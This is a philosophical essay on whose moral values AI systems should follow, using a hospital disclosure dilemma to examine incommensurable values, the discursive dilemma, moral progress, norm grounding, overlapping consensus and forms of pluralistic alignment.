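The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that real values can conflict, that no single measure settles every conflict, and that people lose something whichever value they choose. Anyone who uses a weighted sum, such as Lahoz-Beltra's scores for religious values, assumes that such a measure exists.

Suppose a thoughtful nurse judges that telling the man is neither better nor worse than staying silent. If the two options were exactly equal, any small improvement would tip the balance, so telling him with a counsellor present would be better than silence. But she may not think so. She prefers telling him with a counsellor to telling him without one, yet can't rank either above or below silence. No set of scores, *s*, fits her judgements, because:

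if *s*(tell) = *s*(silence) and *s*(counsellor) > *s*(tell), then *s*(counsellor) > *s*(silence)

Joseph Raz, another philosopher, described this pattern in 1986 as the mark of incommensurable values, meaning values that share no common scale.

One reply is that the nurse may be unsure. Someone who doesn't know which of two sealed boxes holds more money still won't know after a penny is added to one, even though both amounts are measured on the same scale. Another reply is that people settle most moral conflicts by thinking about them. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) takes an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross, in which keeping a promise conflicts with preventing a serious accident. Preventing the accident is the stronger duty, and people can see that without a common unit, but the hospital case is harder.

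A builder can also keep the numbers but use a range of weights instead of a single one. Suppose telling the man scores 8 for honesty and 2 for comfort, silence scores 2 and 8, and telling him with a counsellor scores 8 and 3. If *w* is the weight on honesty and 1 − *w* the weight on comfort, telling him is better than silence when *w* is above 0.5, or above about 0.45 with a counsellor. If reasonable people choose any *w* from 0.3 to 0.7, the program can't rank telling him, with or without a counsellor, against silence. But it always ranks telling him with a counsellor above telling him without one, as the nurse does. It can also reject a comforting lie that scores 0 and 8, because silence is better at every weight in the range.

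Such a program gives fewer verdicts than Lahoz-Beltra's and leaves the remaining choices to people. That would work in a hospital, but not in a car whose brakes have failed, where nobody is available to make the choice.

### A verdict that nobody holds

Suppose the hospital lets the assistant stay silent only if the man accepts his family's custom and the news would seriously harm him now. Three judges consider the case:

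| | Does he accept the custom? | Would the news seriously harm him? | Should the assistant stay silent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for silence while rejecting silence, a combination that no judge holds. If the hospital counts votes on the conditions, the assistant stays silent, and if it counts votes on the outcome, the assistant tells him. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

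Adding a third condition can make the result worse. Suppose the daughter must also speak for the whole family, and each judge doubts a different one of the three conditions. All three judges then want the assistant to tell the man. But each condition has two votes out of three, so a program that counts votes on the conditions will stay silent.

The dilemma affects any system that collects people's reasons as well as their choices. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the dilemma has no general solution. No method can guarantee consistent answers to connected questions if it accepts every consistent set of opinions, treats all judges alike, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the judges' answers to that question.

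The usual reply is to give up one of these requirements. The hospital could vote only on the conditions and derive the outcome from them, which gives the family a reason they can dispute. Or it could adopt all the answers of the judge whose views are closest to the others', so that at least one person agrees with the whole verdict. In the table, though, every pair of judges disagrees on exactly two answers, so no judge is closest. Since the method can decide the outcome, the hospital should choose it before anyone knows whose case is next.

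### Freezing the present consensus

Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, argue that builders of moral machines face a dilemma. Encoding today's consensus will slow moral progress, but if they encode more progressive values, they will lack legitimacy and people will reject the machine.

Their argument needs some idea of progress, but not a complete morality, since a complete one would settle what builders should encode. They therefore propose a Minimal Principle of Moral Progress. A change in a community's values is progress if it alters behaviour in ways that make catastrophic, large-scale suffering substantially less likely, without a corresponding increase in human rights violations. Their main example is a stronger sense of duty towards the environment. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so other changes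 may be progress too.

The principle is easy to accept because it covers so little. It probably doesn't tell us whether wider acceptance of gay couples was progress. It can also be hard to apply in advance, since supporters of nuclear deterrence and supporters of disarmament both claim to be preventing a catastrophe. Deciding whether an increase in rights violations is "corresponding" requires comparing rights with suffering, and Berlin would say the two may have no common measure. But Kenward and Sinclair need only the weaker claim that today's norms could still improve, and few people deny that.

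They then argue that machines will copy the status quo. Universal values such as human rights are too general to settle whether a car should protect its passenger or a pedestrian, so builders have to add others. People tend to trust machines that share their moral judgments, which gives companies a commercial reason to copy their customers' values. This argument applies only partly to today's chatbots, because companies write guidelines for them and the models that Zewail and colleagues tested misjudged non-Western countries most. The same answer about marriage may be conventional to a user in Seattle and radical to one in rural Morocco, so a single chatbot could face both halves of the dilemma.

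Kenward and Sinclair next argue that people will hand moral decisions over to machines. They point out that even some non-religious Jews ask rabbis to decide medical dilemmas for them, and that pilots can rely too heavily on autopilots. A machine's approval may also ease a guilty conscience, as when someone who claims to care about the climate consults an "ethical" travel program and then flies anyway. Once an institution depends on such a system, replacing it becomes difficult, much as English employment law still contains rules from when it governed masters and servants. These are analogies, and Kenward and Sinclair acknowledge that there was little direct evidence because few machines made moral decisions at the time. Later research on whether chatbots lock in their users' beliefs is still preliminary.

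The last step in this half of the argument has a gap. They say progress has come from minorities who won over the majority through argument, example and self-sacrifice. They think it is enough to show that people will sometimes follow a machine instead of a progressive human they might have listened to. But those people might also have listened to someone who wanted to bring back an old injustice. A machine that repeats present norms slows change in both directions. To show that it impedes progress overall, they would need evidence that it keeps people from listening to reformers more often than to reactionaries.

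The other half of the dilemma concerns progressive machines. Kenward and Sinclair argue that a builder who follows prevailing norms can claim "a sort of democratic legitimacy", while one who picks a progressive morality imposes a small group's outlook. The contrast is weaker than they suggest because nobody voted for the norms a company infers from its customers. People who object to those norms may also have no way to challenge them, which was Talat and colleagues' complaint about Delphi. A public body that held hearings and allowed appeals would have a better claim to legitimacy than either builder.

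Kenward and Sinclair expect people to reject a progressive machine for two psychological reasons. People often disparage do-gooders, especially when they want to do what the do-gooder condemns, and they discount outsiders' opinions. Kenward and Sinclair also mention the British protests of 2020 against an algorithm that set school exam grades. But those students had lost marks and university places, so their anger is weak evidence of how people respond to moral advice. Kenward and Sinclair know of no study that tests their prediction directly. It is probably the weakest step in their argument, because an experiment with a persuasive chatbot, cited by Rahman and colleagues, suggests that machines can change people's moral judgements.

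Kenward and Sinclair don't offer a solution, but they suggest that machines can help people decide without computing moral values. A travel program could report the emissions of each flight and leave the decision to the traveller. The hospital assistant can't do this, because staying silent is also a moral choice.

### Changing at the right speed

Delacroix (2018) argues in *Taking Turing by surprise?* that builders have neglected moral change. Builders ask which values a system should have and how to put them in, but not how those values should develop afterwards. Delacroix thinks ethics is permanently unfinished, so finding the right values once is not enough, and a system has to change its moral outlook along with its users. She sees two ways for it to do so.

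An AI system can adopt people's values by inferring them from what people do, but this method will probably miss the importance of civil disobedience. If 9,999 out of 10,000 passengers obey a rule that segregates a bus, the system will infer that people want to obey it and treat the one refusal as noise, even though that refusal may be the start of a moral change.

Alternatively, the system can argue for changes its users aren't ready for. Delacroix thinks people change slowly because their moral views rest on habits, which are painful to break. She thinks computers have no such habits, so they could change faster and in a different direction, until people no longer understood the computers' reasons. The philosopher Regina Rini compares such machines to teenagers, whose strange choices parents should eventually accept as long as the teenagers can explain them. Delacroix accepts this for teenagers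 but thinks it too risky for machines.

Delacroix would prefer systems that advise people and regularly unsettle them. A doctor who uses one might see a short video from the point of view of a patient's relative, then review the values built into the software. Otherwise, she fears people will take a "moral holiday" and lose the ability to question their own practices.

This is a good reply to the worry about laziness, but it doesn't solve the problem of speed. Somebody has to choose the videos, and one from the father's point of view would push the doctor in a different direction than one from the daughter's. Doctors may also stop noticing the videos, and Delacroix quotes G. K. Chesterton's complaint that judges get too used to the court to see the prisoner. She doesn't present any test of the idea. With today's chatbots, the company also controls much of the speed, because it decides when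 to release a new version and what to change.

### Whose decision it is

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) objects that machine ethics often treats ethics as whatever most people believe. Like Talat and colleagues, he points out that majorities can be wrong. A builder can accept this and use a better source of moral views than a survey, but Sparrow's deeper objection applies to every source.

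Sparrow imagines a man, Adam, whose father is in a coma. With intensive treatment, the father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Without it he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps soundly. Sparrow thinks Adam has been shallow, although nobody would say this of a man who lets an app calculate his mortgage or follows a mechanic's advice about his car. Anyone competent could do the mortgage calculation, but the decision about his father remains Adam's, and if he comes to regret it, he will regret what he did rather than what the app said.

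Sparrow adds that the weight of moral advice depends on who gives it. A woman who once had to decide whether to end her own mother's treatment can tell Adam something that a stranger could not, even if both used the same words. A machine has not lived a life and cannot feel remorse, so in his view it can be neither wise nor foolish.

Sparrow allows that a machine could offer the kind of advice found in a book, and such advice may be worth more than he suggests. An app might prompt Adam to ask what his father had said about organ donation. Deferring to someone else is not always shallow either. Patients who ask a rabbi to decide may be taking the matter very seriously. Sparrow could reply that a rabbi, unlike an app, has the moral authority that comes from having lived a life. But then Adam's only mistake was choosing the wrong adviser. Sparrow's view that a person must face the decision alone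 is also only one moral outlook, and other reasonable people think such decisions belong to a family or a congregation.

His point about responsibility is harder to answer. A machine that cannot feel remorse cannot take the blame for a wrong decision. Whether the assistant tells the man his diagnosis or hides it, the hospital is responsible and should name a person who will answer for the choice.

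### Describing without recommending

The simplest constructive reply is to have machines report norms without endorsing them. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, separates two questions that Delphi's answers conflated: what a population thinks people should do, and what the system itself should hold. A racist post is evidence of what some people think, but it should have no influence on what the system holds.

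This separation answers much of the first objection, because a system can describe several communities and their dissenters without choosing between them. Such a description would help the daughter if she asked what families like hers usually do. But her father is asking about a scan, and a description of norms doesn't answer his question. When one person must lose, the system can only pass the decision to someone else.

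### A few first principles

A program that people instruct in ordinary English, like the one in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022), may learn outdated gender standards or racial stereotypes. The remedy, which Olson calls "norm grounding," requires the system to trace a learned norm back to a moral first principle or to another norm it has already grounded.

Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, built such a system with five principles. Four forbid harming others, treating them unfairly, hindering their freedom and hindering their access to resources, and the fifth requires helping them. If people tell the program that kicking dogs is good, it finds in its store of facts that dogs can be harmed and that kicking them is a way of harming them, so it applies the ban on harm and rejects the norm. If no principle applies, it accepts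 the norm as a convention.

To test this, Olson and Forbus took examples of bad behaviour from psychological studies and reversed all the labels. In this "Inverted World", people say that everyone must hit others and eat with their fingers. A good system should reject the first norm and adopt the second:

| | Without principles | With principles |
|---|---|---|
| Moral cases resting on a prohibition | 0 of 27 correct | 27 of 27 |
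| Moral cases resting on the duty to help | 0 of 7 correct | 1 of 7 |
| Conventions adopted | 75 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

The system did badly on helping because a general duty to help doesn't specify which acts it requires. It doesn't imply a duty to share one's lunch, for example, whereas a ban on harm covers every way of harming someone. The only convention the system didn't adopt was talking back to a teacher, which it classed as harm.

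The test somewhat favoured the system. Where the original studies differed on whether an act was a moral matter or a convention, Olson and Forbus chose the label that fitted their principles. They also added missing concepts to the store of facts by hand.

Olson and Forbus admit that they give moral pluralism limited respect, and want a system that can be used to judge a whole society wrong. One example is the Brahmin belief that eating chicken after a funeral is wrong because it harms a soul in the afterlife. They would accept this as a convention but not as a moral rule. Yet Brahmins who hold this belief apply the same ban on harm as the program does. If the builder added the existence of souls and the harm this meal does them to the program's store of facts, the program would presumably class eating the chicken as wrong too. People who share moral principles therefore also need to agree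 about the facts to reach the same verdicts.

Olson also raises the objection that the principles are only the word of whoever encoded them, much as a divine command is the word of God. He replies that very abstract principles depend less on a particular society, but he still takes the objection seriously.

In the hospital, two of the principles conflict. Silence hinders the father's freedom to decide how to spend his last months, and telling him may harm him. Olson and Forbus welcome such contradictions because they reveal a dilemma. They suggest comparing degrees of harm, or changing the world so that the conflict disappears, as anaesthesia did by removing much of the pain of surgery. But comparing harm with lost freedom raises the problem of a common scale again, so the principles don't determine whether to favour the father or the daughter.

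### Agreement for different reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that people with different religions and philosophies can support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. A Catholic may oppose torture because she believes humans are made in God's image, and an atheist may oppose it because it causes suffering. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. Each side fully accepts the shared principle, unlike in a compromise that weights their views against each other. Companies that consult religious groups could look for such overlaps instead of asking each group for a list of its principles.

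Rawls meant his idea of an overlapping consensus for constitutions and basic questions of justice, and he included only outlooks he considered reasonable. Agreement at that level may leave most everyday cases unresolved, as Kenward and Sinclair say of agreement on human rights.

People who disagree about an outcome can sometimes agree on a procedure. The hospital could ask every patient on admission how much he wants to know and whom staff should tell first. A man who accepts his family's custom can name his daughter, and one who doesn't can ask to hear everything himself. This would prevent many conflicts and let a patient depart from his community's norms without having to explain himself.

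Asking the patient would not satisfy every family. The daughter may object that the question itself will frighten her father, or that he should not have to choose. If the hospital asks him anyway, it overrules her by following a rule that puts the individual's choice first. The hospital has no consensus to rely on here, but it can still give her its reasons and a chance to argue for a different rule.

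### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, set out three ways for a language model to reflect more than one outlook. The examples in the last column assume that 60 per cent of the relevant population would tell the man:

| Form | What the model does | What happens in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Gives all the reasonable answers to a question | It explains the case for telling him and the case for silence, which gives the diagnosis away |
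| Steerable pluralism | Faithfully adopts a perspective that someone specifies | It tells him if he does the steering, and stays silent if his daughter does |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a target population does | It tells 60 per cent of such patients and stays silent with the rest |

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of views that a society finds acceptable. Under this approach, a model should give all the reasonable answers to a question. This works well when a user wants advice and nobody else has to act on the answer, for instance when the daughter asks whether she should tell her father.

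The difficulty is defining *W*. Sorensen and colleagues write of "reasonable" answers, while *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes the same form of pluralism as covering "socially acceptable" viewpoints. In South Carolina in 1840, support for abolishing slavery was reasonable but not socially acceptable. A model that used the second definition would have left out abolition and helped to preserve the norms of its day.

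*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes a suggestion that ordinary training already favours answers that present several perspectives, since long answers typically mention a few. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give such answers. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, needed separate models for different communities and another model to merge their answers. These methods may widen the range of answers, but they don't help a machine decide which one to act on.

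Distributional pluralism is useful for predicting survey answers, and researchers usually test it against them. As a rule for action, it amounts to a lottery. Over many cases, a minority of 40 per cent would get its way 40 per cent of the time, which is fairer to the minority than the averaged weights that Feffer and colleagues studied. But two men with the same illness and similar families could get different treatment, and the hospital could give them no reason except chance.

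Steerable pluralism comes closest to giving the assistant an instruction it can follow, provided someone has the authority to steer it. The hospital could adopt a policy of telling patients who ask. The daughter would not get her way, but she would know which rule the hospital had applied and whom to complain to.

The hospital would then have to check that the model follows the policy. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how well models reflected the decision processes of different organisations. In one of the areas it studied, models that differed greatly in this respect made about equally accurate final decisions. Suppose one assistant tells patients who ask, and another obeys whoever spoke to it last. Both will tell the man his diagnosis, because he asked after his daughter made her request. They will differ only if he asks first and she objects before the assistant replies, so a hospital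 that tested only the usual order, in which the patient speaks last, would miss the difference.
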